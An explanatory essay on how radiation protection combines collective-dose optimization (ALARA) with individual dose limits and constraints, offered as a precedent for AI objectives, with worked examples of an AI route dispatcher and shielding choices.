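# Combining aggregate risk optimization with per-person risk caps in AI objectives

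## Two ways to limit risk, and how radiation protection came to use both

Many decisions put people at risk who had no part in making them, such as a regulator's decision to approve a power plant or an AI system's choice of route for a truck full of chemicals. One common way to limit the risk is to minimize total risk, the sum of the expected harm to everyone affected. Another is to set an individual cap, a ceiling on the risk that any one person may have to bear. Radiation protection, the field concerned with exposure to X-rays, radioactive materials and nuclear installations, has combined the two since the 1970s, so it is a useful precedent for anyone who wants to write both into an AI system's objective, the quantity that the system minimizes or maximizes.

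### Two routes

An invented example shows how the rules differ. An AI dispatcher can send hazardous deliveries through a town by two routes. If all trips take Route A, each of the 100 residents along it faces a 40-in-a-million chance per year of dying in an accident. If all trips take Route B, each of the 1,000 residents along it faces a 6-in-a-million chance per year. Risk is proportional to traffic, so halving the trips on a route halves the risk to everyone who lives on it.

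Suppose the dispatcher only minimizes total risk. With every trip on A, the expected number of deaths is 100 × 40 in a million, or 0.004 a year (one death in 250 years, on average). With every trip on B, it is 1,000 × 6 in a million, or 0.006 a year. If *x* is the share of trips on A, the total is 0.006 − 0.002*x*, which falls as *x* rises. The dispatcher therefore sends every trip along A, and the 100 people there bear all the risk.

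If a cap of 10 in a million per person per year replaces that rule, residents of B stay under it however the trips are split. Residents of A reach it when a quarter of the trips pass them, because a quarter of 40 is 10. Any share on A from zero to a quarter is acceptable, and the cap gives the dispatcher no reason to prefer one to another. The dispatcher might send every trip along B, which is the worst split for the total.

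A dispatcher that follows both rules picks the split with the lowest total risk among those that stay within the cap. It sends exactly a quarter of the trips along A.

| Rule | Share of trips on A | Yearly risk to each resident of A | Yearly risk to each resident of B | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimize total risk | All | 40 in a million | None | 0.004 |
| Cap of 10 in a million | Anything from none to a quarter | 0 to 10 in a million | 6 to 4.5 in a million | 0.006 to 0.0055 |
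| Both | A quarter | 10 in a million | 4.5 in a million | 0.0055 |

Compared with minimizing the total alone, the cap adds 0.0015 expected deaths a year, or roughly one more death every 670 years. But it lowers the risk to the residents at greatest risk from 40 in a million to 10 in a million.

All of this arithmetic depends on risk being proportional to traffic. Radiation protection makes a very similar assumption about dose.

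### Dose and the chance of cancer

Radiation protection takes most of its rules from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent charity that the International Congress of Radiology set up in 1928. The ICRP only gives advice, but virtually all national regulations and international standards on the subject build on that advice, as the commission notes in *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007), known as Publication 103.

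Radiation does harm in two ways. A high dose can kill or disable so many cells that a tissue stops working properly. Cataracts and some kinds of skin damage arise this way, and only above a threshold dose. A low dose can still cause a mutation that years later leads to cancer, or to a heritable disease in the person's children. The ICRP calls these effects stochastic, because they are a matter of chance. The dose affects how likely the disease is, but not how severe. At the doses that radiation protection mostly deals with, cancer is the main problem. The ICRP already took that view in its *Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (1977), or Publication 26.

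To manage a chance of cancer, regulators need a measure of exposure that tracks it. That measure is effective dose, and the definitions that make it up, which ICRPaedia's *Quotes from Publications on the System of Radiological Protection* brings together, go in three steps. The starting point is absorbed dose, the energy that radiation deposits per kilogram of tissue. Some kinds of radiation do more damage than others for the same energy, so each kind gets a weight. (In 1977 the ICRP counted alpha particles at twenty times the weight of X-rays.) Organs differ too in how much they contribute to the overall harm, so each organ gets a weight as well, and the organ weights add up to one. In symbols,

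$$H_T = \sum_R w_R D_{T,R}, \qquad E = \sum_T w_T H_T,$$

where $D_{T,R}$ is the absorbed dose to organ $T$ from radiation of kind $R$, $H_T$ is the equivalent dose to that organ, and $E$ is the effective dose. Effective dose comes in sieverts (Sv) or, more often, millisieverts (mSv). If an organ has a weight of 0.1, to take a round number, then 10 mSv to that organ alone counts as an effective dose of 1 mSv, the same as 1 mSv spread evenly over the whole body. A worker who inhaled radioactive dust and a worker who stood near an X-ray source can thus appear on one scale.

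Effective dose is calculated for an idealized "Reference Person", using organ weights averaged over both sexes and all ages. The ICRP recommends it for planning protection and checking compliance with limits, but advises against using it to work out the risk a particular person ran. A per-person cap in millisieverts therefore sets the same dose limit for everyone, although the risk at that dose still varies somewhat with age and sex. The commission accepts this variation, arguing that the system protects both sexes adequately and that separate criteria by age and sex could be needlessly discriminatory.

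### The linear no-threshold model

How much does the chance of cancer rise with dose? The ICRP assumes that below about 100 mSv in a year it rises in proportion to the dose a person receives on top of natural background radiation, with no dose free of risk. This is the linear no-threshold model, or LNT. The slope of the line is about 5% per sievert, which works out at about 5 in 100,000 for a dose of 1 mSv. The 5% refers to detriment, the expected harm to an exposed group, counting both how likely and how severe each effect is. In 1977 the commission wrote the health detriment to a group of $P$ people as

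$$G = P \sum_i p_i g_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the (small) probability of effect $i$ and $g_i$ is a weight for its severity.

This formula shows why LNT allows doses to be added. If every $p_i$ is a constant times the dose, and no $g_i$ depends on the dose, then the detriment to a population is a constant times the sum of everybody's doses. Take 100 people who receive 10 mSv each and 1,000 people who receive 1 mSv each. Both groups have a combined dose of 1 sievert, and under LNT both have the same expected detriment of 0.05. The two detriments would differ if the relationship between dose and harm were not linear. If doses under 5 mSv were harmless, the larger group would suffer no harm. If harm grew with the square of the dose, the smaller group would suffer ten times as much as the larger one. The ICRP stated in 1977 that simple summation is valid only if the relationship is linear and severity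 does not depend on dose.

It also had a fallback argument that needs fewer assumptions. Everyone receives some natural background radiation. When a practice adds only a little to that, the extra harm should be very nearly proportional to the sum of the added doses, even if nobody knows the constant of proportionality, because almost any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. This argument justifies adding small doses together, but it doesn't establish how much harm the sum represents, since the constant might be tiny.

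From the start, the commission has presented LNT as an assumption. In 1977 it called proportionality a cautious assumption whose reliability "has not yet been established". It noted that many effects seen in the laboratory fit a curve with a linear and a squared term, $E = aD + bD^2$ (here $E$ is the effect and $D$ the absorbed dose), in which the linear term dominates at low doses and the squared term at high ones. It also warned that if the line overstates the risk of radiation, people may choose a more dangerous alternative that doesn't involve radiation. Thirty years later the ICRP still described LNT as a prudent basis for protection at low doses. Some scientists reject it, and the dispute has become political in the United States.

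LNT also implies that a cap on dose cannot eliminate cancer risk. Where harm has a threshold, as with cataracts, a regulator can set the limit below it, and everyone under the limit is safe from that harm. If cancer had a threshold too, a cap set there would bring the total risk to zero and leave nothing to optimize. Under LNT it has none, so the ICRP concludes that nobody can derive a clear line between "safe" and "dangerous", that some risk remains at any dose, and that the level of protection has to depend on what people deem acceptable. A person just below the limit still bears a risk, and lowering that person's dose further is worth doing if it can be done at reasonable cost. A field that accepts LNT therefore also needs a rule for doses below the limit.

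### From a tolerance level to three principles

Radiation protection began with caps alone. The first recommendations, in 1928, protected medical staff by restricting their working hours with radiation sources. The ICRP now estimates that this corresponded to about 1,000 mSv a year for each person. New recommendations in 1934 implied a safe threshold at about ten times today's annual limit for workers. The 1951 proposals kept this idea of a tolerable dose and allowed around 3 mSv a week. Given what the commission then believed, a cap was enough, because it wanted to prevent effects that occur only above a threshold dose.

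By 1954 there was reason to doubt that belief. American radiologists were developing more cancers than expected, and the first signs of excess leukemia had appeared among survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan. Nobody could show whether a threshold for such diseases existed. The commission therefore advised making every effort to reduce exposures "to the lowest possible level".

Taken literally, that advice would rule out almost any use of radiation, since exposure is usually lowest without the source. The ICRP gradually relaxed the wording, asking for exposures "as low as practicable" in 1959, "as low as readily achievable" in 1966, and "as low as reasonably achievable", with economic and social considerations taken into account, in 1973. The field calls optimization ALARA, after the initials of that last phrase. The commission also kept using caps. By 1956, military and industrial uses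 of nuclear energy were exposing people far from any hospital, and that year the commission set limits for the public as well as for workers.

Both elements were present by the late 1950s. Publication 26 combined them into one system in 1977, after the ICRP had made its first numerical estimate of the cancer risk. The system had three principles, which the field still uses: nobody should adopt a practice unless it brings a positive net benefit (justification), all exposures should be as low as reasonably achievable (optimization), and no individual's dose should exceed the recommended limits (limitation).

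The ICRP also wanted limits because balancing costs and benefits "does not always provide sufficient protection for the individual", a reason that does not depend on thresholds. The commission observed that most decisions rest on some balancing of this kind, and that it is sensible to adjust a practice until the benefit to society is as large as possible. But limits are necessary where the benefits and the harm go to different people, as happens to the residents of route A if the deliveries serve the rest of the town. The 1977 text describes the limits as a "boundary condition" on optimization. The dispatcher with both rules likewise searches for the lowest total only among the options that the cap permits.

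In 1990 the commission revised the system, partly because new data from Hiroshima and Nagasaki had raised its risk estimates. It lowered the dose limits and put more emphasis on a different kind of cap, the dose constraint. A dose limit caps what one person receives in a period from all regulated sources together. A dose constraint is a lower cap on what one person may receive from a single source, and planners set it in advance to bound optimization. The ICRP justifies constraints on grounds of fairness, because optimization involves economic and social judgments that are likely to produce inequity. For instance, where protecting a few heavily exposed people is expensive, even an honest weighing of costs may leave them exposed.

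Publication 103 kept the three principles in 2007 and worded them more fully. ICRPaedia, the commission's educational website, quotes the main passages. Justification requires that any decision which changes people's exposure do more good than harm. The commission does not require the decision to be the best of all alternatives, a search it considers beyond the responsibility of radiation protection authorities. In the two-route example, justification would mean deciding whether the deliveries should take place at all, which the dispatcher never does.

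Optimization requires the likelihood of exposure, the number of people exposed and the size of each person's dose to be as low as reasonably achievable. To avoid "severely inequitable outcomes of this optimisation procedure", the commission added that there should be "restrictions on the doses or risks to individuals from a particular source". Limitation applies to planned situations and requires each person's total dose from regulated sources, excluding medical exposure as a patient, to stay within the limits.

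The system thus caps individual doses twice, with constraints inside the optimization of each source and limits on each person's total dose from all regulated sources. An operator can apply a constraint knowing only the doses that its own source gives the people around it, but applying a limit requires adding up each person's doses from every regulated source. The ICRP gives priority to assessing sources because action can be taken at a source. The dispatcher's cap of 10 in a million is a constraint. It covers the risk from one fleet of trucks, and it would stay the same if the residents of route A also lived next to a chemical plant.

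## Adding up risk: collective dose and the ALARA calculation

The phrase "as low as reasonably achievable" does not specify how low is reasonable. The ICRP proposed a way to work that out in 1983, in *Cost-Benefit Analysis in the Optimization of Radiation Protection* (Publication 37). A shield, for example, costs money and reduces the dose people receive. Each added layer reduces it by less than the one before, and at some thickness another layer is no longer worth its price. To find that thickness, a planner has to express the harm from radiation and the cost of the shield in the same unit.

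### From doses to a cost

The calculation starts with collective dose, the sum of the effective doses of all the people exposed to a source. If the source exposes several groups, with $N_j$ people in group $j$ receiving $H_j$ each, then

$$S = \sum_j N_j H_j,$$

in man-sieverts. (American regulators count in person-rem, and 100 person-rem make one man-sievert.) Under LNT the health detriment is proportional to $S$, and in 1983 the ICRP put the constant at 1.65% per sievert, about a third of the present figure.

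The planner then assigns a sum of money, α, to each man-sievert. The cost of the detriment is $Y = \alpha S$, and it can stand next to $X$, the cost of protection. Publication 37 gives the net benefit of a practice to society as

$$B = V - (P + X + Y),$$

where $V$ is the gross benefit and $P$ the cost of production without any protection. More protection raises $X$ and lowers $Y$. If it leaves $V$ and $P$ alone, the net benefit is greatest where $X + Y$ is smallest. That usually holds for walls and filters. It can fail for patients, since an X-ray at a lower dose may give the doctor a worse picture.

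Write $w$ for the level of protection, such as the thickness of a shield. The whole problem is then to choose $w$ so that

$$X(w) + \alpha S(w) \text{ is as small as possible, with } H_i(w) \le H_L \text{ for every person } i,$$

where $H_i$ is that person's dose and $H_L$ the dose limit. There is one inequality for each exposed person.

Checking individual dose limits and adding up collective dose call for different dose estimates. To check a limit, planners commonly use cautious models that tend to overestimate doses, which does no harm if the only question is whether anyone might exceed the limit. In the collective sum, overestimates would make a shield look more valuable than it is, so the ICRP asked for realistic models there.

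### Choosing a shield

Suppose a plant's managers want to protect the crew that maintains a pump. They can do nothing or install one of three shields. All costs and doses in this invented example are for one year.

| Option | Cost of protection, *X* | Collective dose, *S* (man-sieverts) | *X + Y* if α = 100,000 | *X + Y* if α = 500,000 | *X + Y* if α = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 0 | 1.0 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
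| A | 20,000 | 0.6 | **80,000** | 320,000 | 620,000 |
| B | 60,000 | 0.35 | 95,000 | **235,000** | 410,000 |
| C | 150,000 | 0.25 | 175,000 | 275,000 | **400,000** |

The best choice is A at the lowest α, B at the middle one, and C at the highest. Going from no shield to A costs 20,000 and saves 0.4 man-sieverts, which is 50,000 per man-sievert. Going from A to B costs 160,000 per man-sievert, and going from B to C costs 900,000. The planner keeps buying protection as long as the next step costs less than α per man-sievert. So A is best when α is between 50,000 and 160,000, B when it is between 160,000 and 900,000, and C when it is above 900,000.

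A cap on individual dose can overrule this calculation. If 50 people share the work equally, each receives 20 mSv without a shield, 12 mSv with shield A, 7 mSv with B and 5 mSv with C. A constraint of 10 mSv per person rules out shield A and working without a shield. A planner with an α of 100,000 would then have to install B, although A has the lower total cost.

When thickness can vary continuously, calculus replaces the table. Publication 37 uses a plain wall as its example. Its cost rises in proportion to thickness, at $c$ per centimeter, say, and the dose behind it falls exponentially, so that $S(w) = S_0 e^{-\mu w}$. Setting the derivative of $cw + \alpha S_0 e^{-\mu w}$ to zero gives

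$$w^* = \frac{1}{\mu}\ln\frac{\alpha \mu S_0}{c}, \qquad S(w^*) = \frac{c}{\alpha\mu}.$$

If $\alpha\mu S_0$ is less than $c$, no extra thickness is worth buying. Otherwise, a stronger source gets a thicker wall, but the collective dose that remains behind the best wall depends only on α, the material's cost, and how well it absorbs radiation, not on the strength of the source. Doubling α halves the remaining dose.

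### What α stands for

An engineer can estimate the cost of a shield and the dose behind it, but α can't be measured. Someone has to choose it, and most of the moral judgment in the calculation lies in that choice. In the example, the three right-hand columns cover the same shields and crew, and the recommended shield differs only because α differs. With a detriment of 5% per sievert, an α of 100,000 means paying 2 million to prevent one expected case of serious harm, and an α of 1,000,000 means paying 20 million.

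The ICRP accepted that α rests on a value judgment by whoever makes the decision. When critics objected to putting a price on life, it replied that money spent on one safety measure can't be spent on another, so every safety decision puts some value on health. This seems right as far as it goes. A plant that stops at shield B has declined to pay 900,000 per man-sievert avoided, even if nobody wrote a figure down. A fixed budget doesn't avoid the judgment either, because whoever set the budget has already made it.

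The older of the two main ways to arrive at a figure, the human capital method, counts the income that an early death takes out of the economy. The European ALARA Network's *Optimization of Radiation Protection* (2019) applies it to French figures for 2014. Income per head was €31,000, a fatal radiation-induced cancer shortens life by about 16 years, and the chance of one is 5.6% per sievert, which gives about €27,800 per man-sievert. The ICRP had pointed out in 1983 that if the analyst counts only net earnings, the early death of a retired person comes out as a gain. It regarded the method's result as the least that anyone should spend to avoid a premature death.

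The newer method starts with what people would pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying, and scales that amount up to one expected death to get the "value of a statistical life". The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC (2022), multiplies such a value by a risk coefficient. In 1995 it used a value of $3 million and a coefficient of 7.3 in 10,000 per rem, and rounded the product to $2,000 per person-rem. In 2022 it used $9 million and 5.8 in 10,000, which gave $5,200 per person-rem, or $520,000 per man-sievert. Although the risk coefficient fell, α more than doubled because the value of a statistical life had tripled.

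Other organizations have chosen very different figures. *The values and the uses of the reference monetary value* (Andresz, Jobert and Schieber, 2020) reports a 2017 survey of nuclear regulators and utilities. Électricité de France (EDF), which runs the French reactors, has since replaced its values, as *The evolution of the reference monetary value of the man.sievert* (2022) describes. Where the table shows a range for one organization, α rises with the workers' doses.

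| Organization | Date of value or survey | α per man-sievert | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC, United States | 1995 | $200,000 | NRC |
| NRC, United States | 2022 | $520,000 | NRC |
| Czech regulator | 2017 | €19,000 to €95,000 | Andresz and colleagues |
| Slovak regulator | 2017 | €33,000 to €660,000 | Andresz and colleagues |
| Cernavoda plant, Romania | 2010 | €570,000 | Andresz and colleagues |
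| Cofrentes plant, Spain | 2012 | €5,000,000 | Andresz and colleagues |
| Tokyo Electric Power, at Fukushima | 2015 | €44,500 to €8,900,000 | Andresz and colleagues |
| EDF, France | 2002 | €650,000 to €1,800,000 | Andresz and colleagues |
| EDF, France | 2022 | €4,500,000 (at most €7,000,000) | *The evolution of the reference monetary value of the man.sievert* |

If the costs in the pump example are in dollars or euros, the lowest Czech value would justify no shield, the NRC's would justify B, and EDF's would easily justify C. The NRC also recommends repeating an analysis with α 50% lower and 50% higher. B is still the best choice at both of those values, $260,000 and $780,000, so a planner could choose it without knowing α exactly.

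Part of the spread comes from differences in method and national income. But some utilities pay far more than expected harm alone would explain. France's official value of a statistical life, €3 million in 2010 prices, would give about €170,000 per man-sievert at a risk of 5.6% per sievert. EDF's figure is more than 25 times that. EDF says it adjusted the figure for risk aversion, in line with its own protection policy.

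American nuclear plants had a more commercial reason to put a high value on avoided dose. A 1994 review for the NRC by J. W. Baum of Brookhaven National Laboratory, *Value of Public Health and Safety Actions and Radiation Dose Avoided*, reports that the plants valued a person-rem at $7,343 on average in 1992, when the regulator still used $1,000. Many of their workers had doses close to the limit, and replacing a worker who reached it cost about $50,000. The plants' valuations therefore included the cost of the individual cap as well as the harm from radiation. Using such a figure for α and also imposing a separate cap would partly count the cap twice.

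A single α also implies that a man-sievert is worth the same whoever receives it, which not everyone in the field accepts. Ahmed and Daw, in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Radiation Protection* (1980), an article from the International Atomic Energy Agency, note that a man-sievert saved among workers need not count the same as one saved among the public. For pollution that crosses a border, the ICRP said that a country should value a man-sievert abroad at least as highly as one at home.

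### ALARA in daily practice

Nuclear plants seldom do this calculation. The ICRP did not suggest it for daily operations, where it expected staff to follow simpler rules and try generally to keep doses down. Utilities operating 176 of the 220 reactors in the 2017 survey had adopted an α. Those that described their practice used it ten times a year at most, for large projects such as decontaminating a circuit or installing a filtration system. They did not base decisions on it alone, and quite often went ahead with projects that cost more per man-sievert than α.

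Utilities in Belgium, Finland, South Korea, the United Kingdom and most of Japan had no α but said they still always applied ALARA. Some considered a single number too crude for projects that differ so much. Eight American plants had dropped their α values on the advice of their legal departments.

Most of ALARA is planning jobs. In the European ALARA Network's account, planners first estimate the dose a job would give with the protection already in place, and use that estimate to decide how much effort to put into the analysis. They work out when and where the dose arises, who receives it and how. Then they list ways to reduce it, such as removing some of the radioactive material beforehand, putting up shielding, shortening the work or sending fewer people. For each option they estimate the dose saved, the cost and the side effects, including the dose to the workers who install the shielding.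 They check whether errors in their estimates would change the choice, write down the decision, and later compare the doses with the forecast.

Much of this consists of answering simple questions on a checklist. Is the task essential? Does it need this many people, and could some of them stand farther away? Afterwards the team discusses whether its tools were ready on time, whether other jobs got in the way, and what could have raised the dose.

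A good idea at this stage may make it unnecessary to put a price on dose. Workers at the Point Lepreau reactor in Canada used to reach into the fueling machine with a long-handled tool to pull out an inspection head that had been inside the core. According to NB Power's *2024 Point Lepreau Nuclear Generating Station Environmental Protection Report*, they noticed that the machine's own ram could push the head out instead. This let them stand farther away and measure the radiation as the head emerged. If it was higher than expected, they could draw the head back in and flush it with water. Ahmed and Daw pointed out in 1980 that a rough idea of α is enough when a large dose reduction is cheap or a trivial one is very expensive.

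In the cases between, a "reasonable" choice is one that a group of people can defend after looking at the options. Some groups score each option between 0 and 1 on every relevant factor, which can include factors that are hard to price. Others rely on expert judgment and on what similar plants do. The guidebook calls ALARA an obligation of means and not of results. A plant has to show that it looked for ways to reduce doses and weighed them properly, and no particular dose proves that it did. An inspector can check a dose limit by reading a dosimeter, but has to judge ALARA from procedures and records. An AI system that minimized $X + Y$ would lack this room for judgment, because it would need a value of α for every decision.

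### Doses have fallen, for several reasons

Collective dose at American reactors has fallen a lot. *Occupational Radiation Exposure at Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors and Other Facilities 2024* (Brock, Hagemeyer and Holcomb, 2026) reports an average of 53 person-rem (0.53 man-sieverts) per reactor for 2024. The average was 95 person-rem for boiling-water reactors, which send steam from the core straight to the turbine, and 32 for pressurized-water reactors, which keep the core's water in a separate loop. Draft NRC tables for the same report show that the average for boiling-water reactors fell from 327 person-rem in 1994 to 111 in 2018.

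Collective dose fell even though electricity output per boiling-water reactor rose by more than half between 1994 and 2018. Most of the reduction came from lower individual doses. The average among workers with a measurable dose fell from 3.1 mSv to 1.2 mSv, while the number of these workers fell from 1,059 per reactor to 945. Sharing the same work among more people can satisfy a per-person cap, but it leaves the collective dose unchanged.

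It is much harder to say how much of the fall is due to ALARA. The Information System on Occupational Exposure (ISOE, 2025), a forum of utilities and regulators, attributes the worldwide decline since the early 1990s to ALARA regulations, new technology, changes in plant design, better water chemistry and support from senior managers. These causes overlap, since ALARA is one reason for a plant to buy the technology or improve the chemistry.

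Other causes have little to do with ALARA. Workers receive much of their dose during outages, when the plant shuts down for refueling and maintenance. The NRC attributed a drop from 96 to 83 person-rem per reactor between 2009 and 2010 to an 11% cut in outage hours. Owners want short outages anyway, because a reactor that is off sells no electricity. Design matters too, since one of the two reactor types gives its workers three times the dose of the other, even though both have to follow ALARA. The number of boiling-water reactors also fell from 37 to 31 over the three decades, which would have lowered the average if the ones that closed had higher doses than the rest. Plants cut collective dose by more than two-thirds while producing more power, but no comparable group of reactors had dose limits without ALARA, so we can't tell how much they would have cut without it.

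### Objections to the sum

Reactor workers are identifiable people whose doses the plants measure. Collective dose becomes more contentious when it covers whole populations.

Suppose a consumer product gives 100 million people one microsievert each, less than a thousandth of what they get from natural sources in a year. The collective dose is 100 man-sieverts, which at a risk of 5% per sievert implies five cancer deaths. About 20 million of these people will die of cancer anyway, so no study could detect five more. A newspaper can still print the number, and the same dose per person across a larger population would give a more alarming one.

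The ICRP's position on such figures has changed. In 1983 it wrote that collective dose and risk factors together could give a "statistical prediction" of the number of cancers from a practice. Publication 103, in 2007, rejected that use. Collective dose is there for comparing technologies and protective measures, mainly for workers, and calculating cancer deaths from trivial doses to large populations is something to avoid. (In 1999 the commission's chairman, Roger Clarke, had gone further and proposed building the system on each person's "controllable dose" instead.)

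This reply works well when the options cost the same. If one filter leaves half the collective dose of another, it is the better filter however steeply harm rises with dose, as long as the two are proportional. But the full ALARA calculation weighs dose against money, so the steepness matters. The NRC's α is the expected number of deaths per person-rem multiplied by a price. If the number of deaths is too uncertain to publish, then $Y$ is just as uncertain, and so is the conclusion that a given filter is worth buying. The objection also has a limit, because the five deaths could still happen even if nobody could observe them. Dropping all trivial doses from the sum assumes that their total harm is negligible, which is also unproven.

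Time raises a related problem. Some radioactive materials last for many thousands of years, and Publication 37 adds up their effects with a collective dose commitment,

$$S^c = \int_0^\infty \dot{S}(t)\,dt,$$

where $\dot{S}(t)$ is the collective dose per year at time $t$. Take a waste store that leaks slowly enough to add 0.01 man-sieverts a year for 100,000 years. The total is 1,000 man-sieverts, and 99% of it falls on people who will live more than a thousand years from now. Nobody knows how many of them there will be, or whether cancer will still kill them. Economists usually give less weight to costs the later they fall. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the whole 100,000 years would count for about as much as the first 33 years do without discounting, so the choice of rate changes the answer by a factor of 3,000. The ICRP called the discounting of future harm controversial and left it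 to national authorities.

Comparing options sometimes removes the difficulty. Suppose one store holds its waste for 300 years and another for 500, and after that the material disperses as it would have without any store. The two totals then differ only by the dose from the material between years 300 and 500, because all later doses are the same for both options and cancel. If one option leaks and the other never does, nothing cancels. In that case, Publication 103 advises breaking the total down by when, where and by whom the dose is received. A planner can then see how much of it falls in the next century, where the estimates are fairly good, and how much rests on guesses about the remote future.

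The ICRP also uses this breakdown to answer the complaint that a sum hides who bears the risk. One man-sievert could be 50 workers at 20 mSv each or a million people at one microsievert each. Suppose a plant can afford only one of two improvements. The first halves the dose to the million people and avoids 0.5 man-sieverts, though no individual would notice the difference. The second halves the dose to ten of the workers and avoids 0.1 man-sieverts. A planner who looks only at $S$ will choose the first. Publication 37 acknowledged that large groups at low doses can dominate the sum, and that an authority might want to pay special attention to a small group near the limit.

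Separate totals for the workers and the public would make the choice explicit, but the planner would still have to decide how much more a sievert matters when it falls on someone who already has a high dose. Publication 37 offers an optional extra term for this, with its own price, β. However high that price, a large enough saving elsewhere could outweigh it. Only the inequalities, one for each person, rule out a dose regardless of the savings.

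## Capping each person's risk: dose limits, constraints and dose records

Each of those inequalities needs a numerical limit. The ICRP's dose limit for workers is 20 mSv a year, averaged over five years, with no more than 50 mSv in any one year. For members of the public, it is 1 mSv a year. Both limits apply only to planned situations, where somebody has chosen to run a source of radiation and can control it, and both exclude natural background radiation.

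Within the limits, planners set a dose constraint for each source. For emergencies, and for exposures that already exist when authorities decide how to respond, such as radon gas seeping into houses, they instead use a reference level. This is a ceiling on the dose that people will still receive after the authorities have acted. If the reference level is 50 mSv, planners should reject an evacuation plan that would leave some residents with 80 mSv and look for a better one. A plan that leaves 30 mSv is within the reference level, but planners still have to lower doses further if they reasonably can.

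Cooper, Bouffler and colleagues (2009) set out most of these values in *Application of the 2007 Recommendations of the ICRP to the UK*, their advice for Britain's Health Protection Agency. The table's last column uses the ICRP's risk estimate of about 5% per sievert.

| Cap | Value | Chance of fatal cancer from a dose at the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Dose limit, workers | 20 mSv a year (five-year average) | 1 in 1,000 |
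| Dose limit, workers, highest single year | 50 mSv | 1 in 400 |
| Dose limit, public | 1 mSv a year | 1 in 20,000 |
| Constraint on one source, workers | Between 1 and 20 mSv a year | Up to 1 in 1,000 |
| Constraint on one source, public | 1 mSv a year or less | Up to 1 in 20,000 |
| Reference level, radon at home | At most 10 mSv a year | 1 in 2,000 |
| Reference level, emergencies | Between 20 and 100 mSv | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200 |

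In the first row, "1 in 1,000" is the chance that one year's dose will eventually kill the worker. A worker who spent 40 years at the limit would have a risk of about 4%. For someone who received the full public limit every year for 70 years, the NRC gives an added risk of 0.35%.

The ICRP's bands depend largely on who benefits. The cap is 1 mSv or less where society benefits but the exposed person does not, and can be as high as 20 mSv where the exposed person usually gains something, such as a wage. The highest band is for extreme situations in which the source is out of control. National authorities then choose a value within the band.

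Effective dose can also be low even when one part of the body receives a heavy dose. The skin has an organ weight of only 0.01, so 500 mSv to all of it adds 5 mSv to a worker's effective dose. The ICRP therefore sets separate limits for the skin, the hands and feet, and the lens of the eye. In June 2025, a radioactive particle on a contractor's cheek set off the exit check at the Cattenom plant in France. The operator reported a dose over the annual limit, according to the Laka Foundation's *External contamination of a worker beyond the annual statutory limit*.

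### Four sources and one person

Constraints are used as well as limits because one person can be exposed to several sources. Suppose a woman lives near a power station, a hospital, a research reactor and a waste store, and each exposes her to a little radiation. The first column of doses shows what might happen if the public limit of 1 mSv were the only cap, and the second adds a constraint of 0.25 mSv on each source.

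| Source | Her yearly dose, limit only (mSv) | Her yearly dose, with constraints (mSv) |
|---|---|---|
| Power station | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Hospital | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Research reactor | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Waste store | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Total | 1.20 | 0.95 |

Without constraints, each of four operators can truthfully report giving a person a dose well under 1 mSv even though that person's total is over the limit. None of the operators knows the total, and it isn't obvious which of them should cut back. Constraints let each operator check its own share without asking the others, and the four shares together cannot exceed the limit.

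Separate constraints can rule out a cheaper way to keep her total dose low. Suppose the power station could get from 0.40 to 0.25 mSv only at enormous expense, while the other three sources could cheaply go down to 0.10 mSv each. If the power station stayed at 0.40 and the others made their cuts, her total would be 0.70 mSv, lower than the total in the table, but the power station would be breaking its constraint. A regulator who knew the costs could give the power station a larger share and the others smaller ones. The guarantee also depends on the number of sources. If a fifth opened nearby with the same constraint, her dose could reach 1.25 mSv, so the regulator has to leave room for new sources or revise everyone's share.

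In the United States, the NRC currently sets a constraint of 0.1 mSv a year on airborne releases from most of its licensees other than power reactors, so ten sources at that level would together expose a person to the public limit. In July 2026 it proposed raising the constraint to 0.25 mSv, which would reduce that number to four. When the Environmental Protection Agency reviewed the present constraint, it found that none of the 412 facilities it examined exceeded 0.1 mSv a year, and that most gave nobody more than 0.01 mSv.

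Neighbors don't wear dosimeters, so the operator checks this by calculating the dose to a hypothetical person who lives close by and eats local food. This person represents the people with the highest exposure. Long-lived material from past releases can build up in the environment and keep exposing people, which complicates the calculation. Cooper and colleagues recommend counting those doses toward the limit too.

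The two caps also differ in force. If someone's dose exceeds the constraint, the ICRP wants an investigation, but doesn't think the excess alone should always lead to regulatory action. Limits are law in many countries. In the European Union, *General principles of radiation protection*, Article 5 of a 2013 directive, prohibits the sum of a person's doses in planned situations from exceeding the limits.

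### Who keeps the count

Enforcing a dose limit requires a running total of each person's dose, which is fairly easy to keep for a worker who stays with one employer. American licensees must train workers who may receive more than 1 mSv in a year and monitor the individual doses of those who may receive more than 5 mSv, a tenth of the annual limit.

An annual cap is harder to enforce for people who travel from plant to plant during outages. A worker could receive 8 mSv at each of four plants, for a total of 32 mSv, while each plant recorded a dose far below 20 mSv. To prevent this, a European directive of 1990, since replaced, required member states to set up a monitoring system and issue an individual document to workers from outside firms who were likely to receive more than 6 mSv a year. *Radiological protection of outside workers* (2006), from the trade union publication HESA Newsletter,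 explains that the contractor had to make sure its employees were protected, the plant operator handled protection on site, and the document was updated after each job. A worker who arrives at a third plant with 14 mSv on record has only 6 mSv left under an annual cap of 20 mSv.

Under the averaging rule, someone who received 45 mSv last year may receive 55 mSv over the next four, so an employer needs five years of records to know how much more that person can receive. Cooper and colleagues recommended that Britain drop the averaging and apply a limit of 20 mSv to every year. Very few British workers had exceeded 20 mSv in a year, so the flexibility had little practical use.

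A European survey found that countries interpreted the directive differently, some covering outside workers only in the nuclear sector and others including those in hospitals. France reported 17,000 outside workers to the survey, while its own radiation protection institute counted 31,174 in 2004. Given the differing interpretations, this gap doesn't prove that thousands of workers lacked records.

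Even a complete dose record cannot prevent a single large exposure, because it shows a dose only after the person has received it. The Laka Foundation's *Overexposure of a worker* describes a French maintenance worker who looked after heating and cooling systems on customers' sites, and whose dosimetry showed an apparent dose of 156 mSv between October 2018 and January 2019. The worker's limit was 1 mSv a year.

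A dose record also leaves out every hazard other than radiation. Michel Lallier, a union official at the Chinon nuclear plant, told the HESA Newsletter (2006) that the most exposed subcontractors often stripped asbestos or cleaned chemical plants when they weren't working at nuclear sites. Two workers with the same recorded dose may therefore have very different cancer risks.

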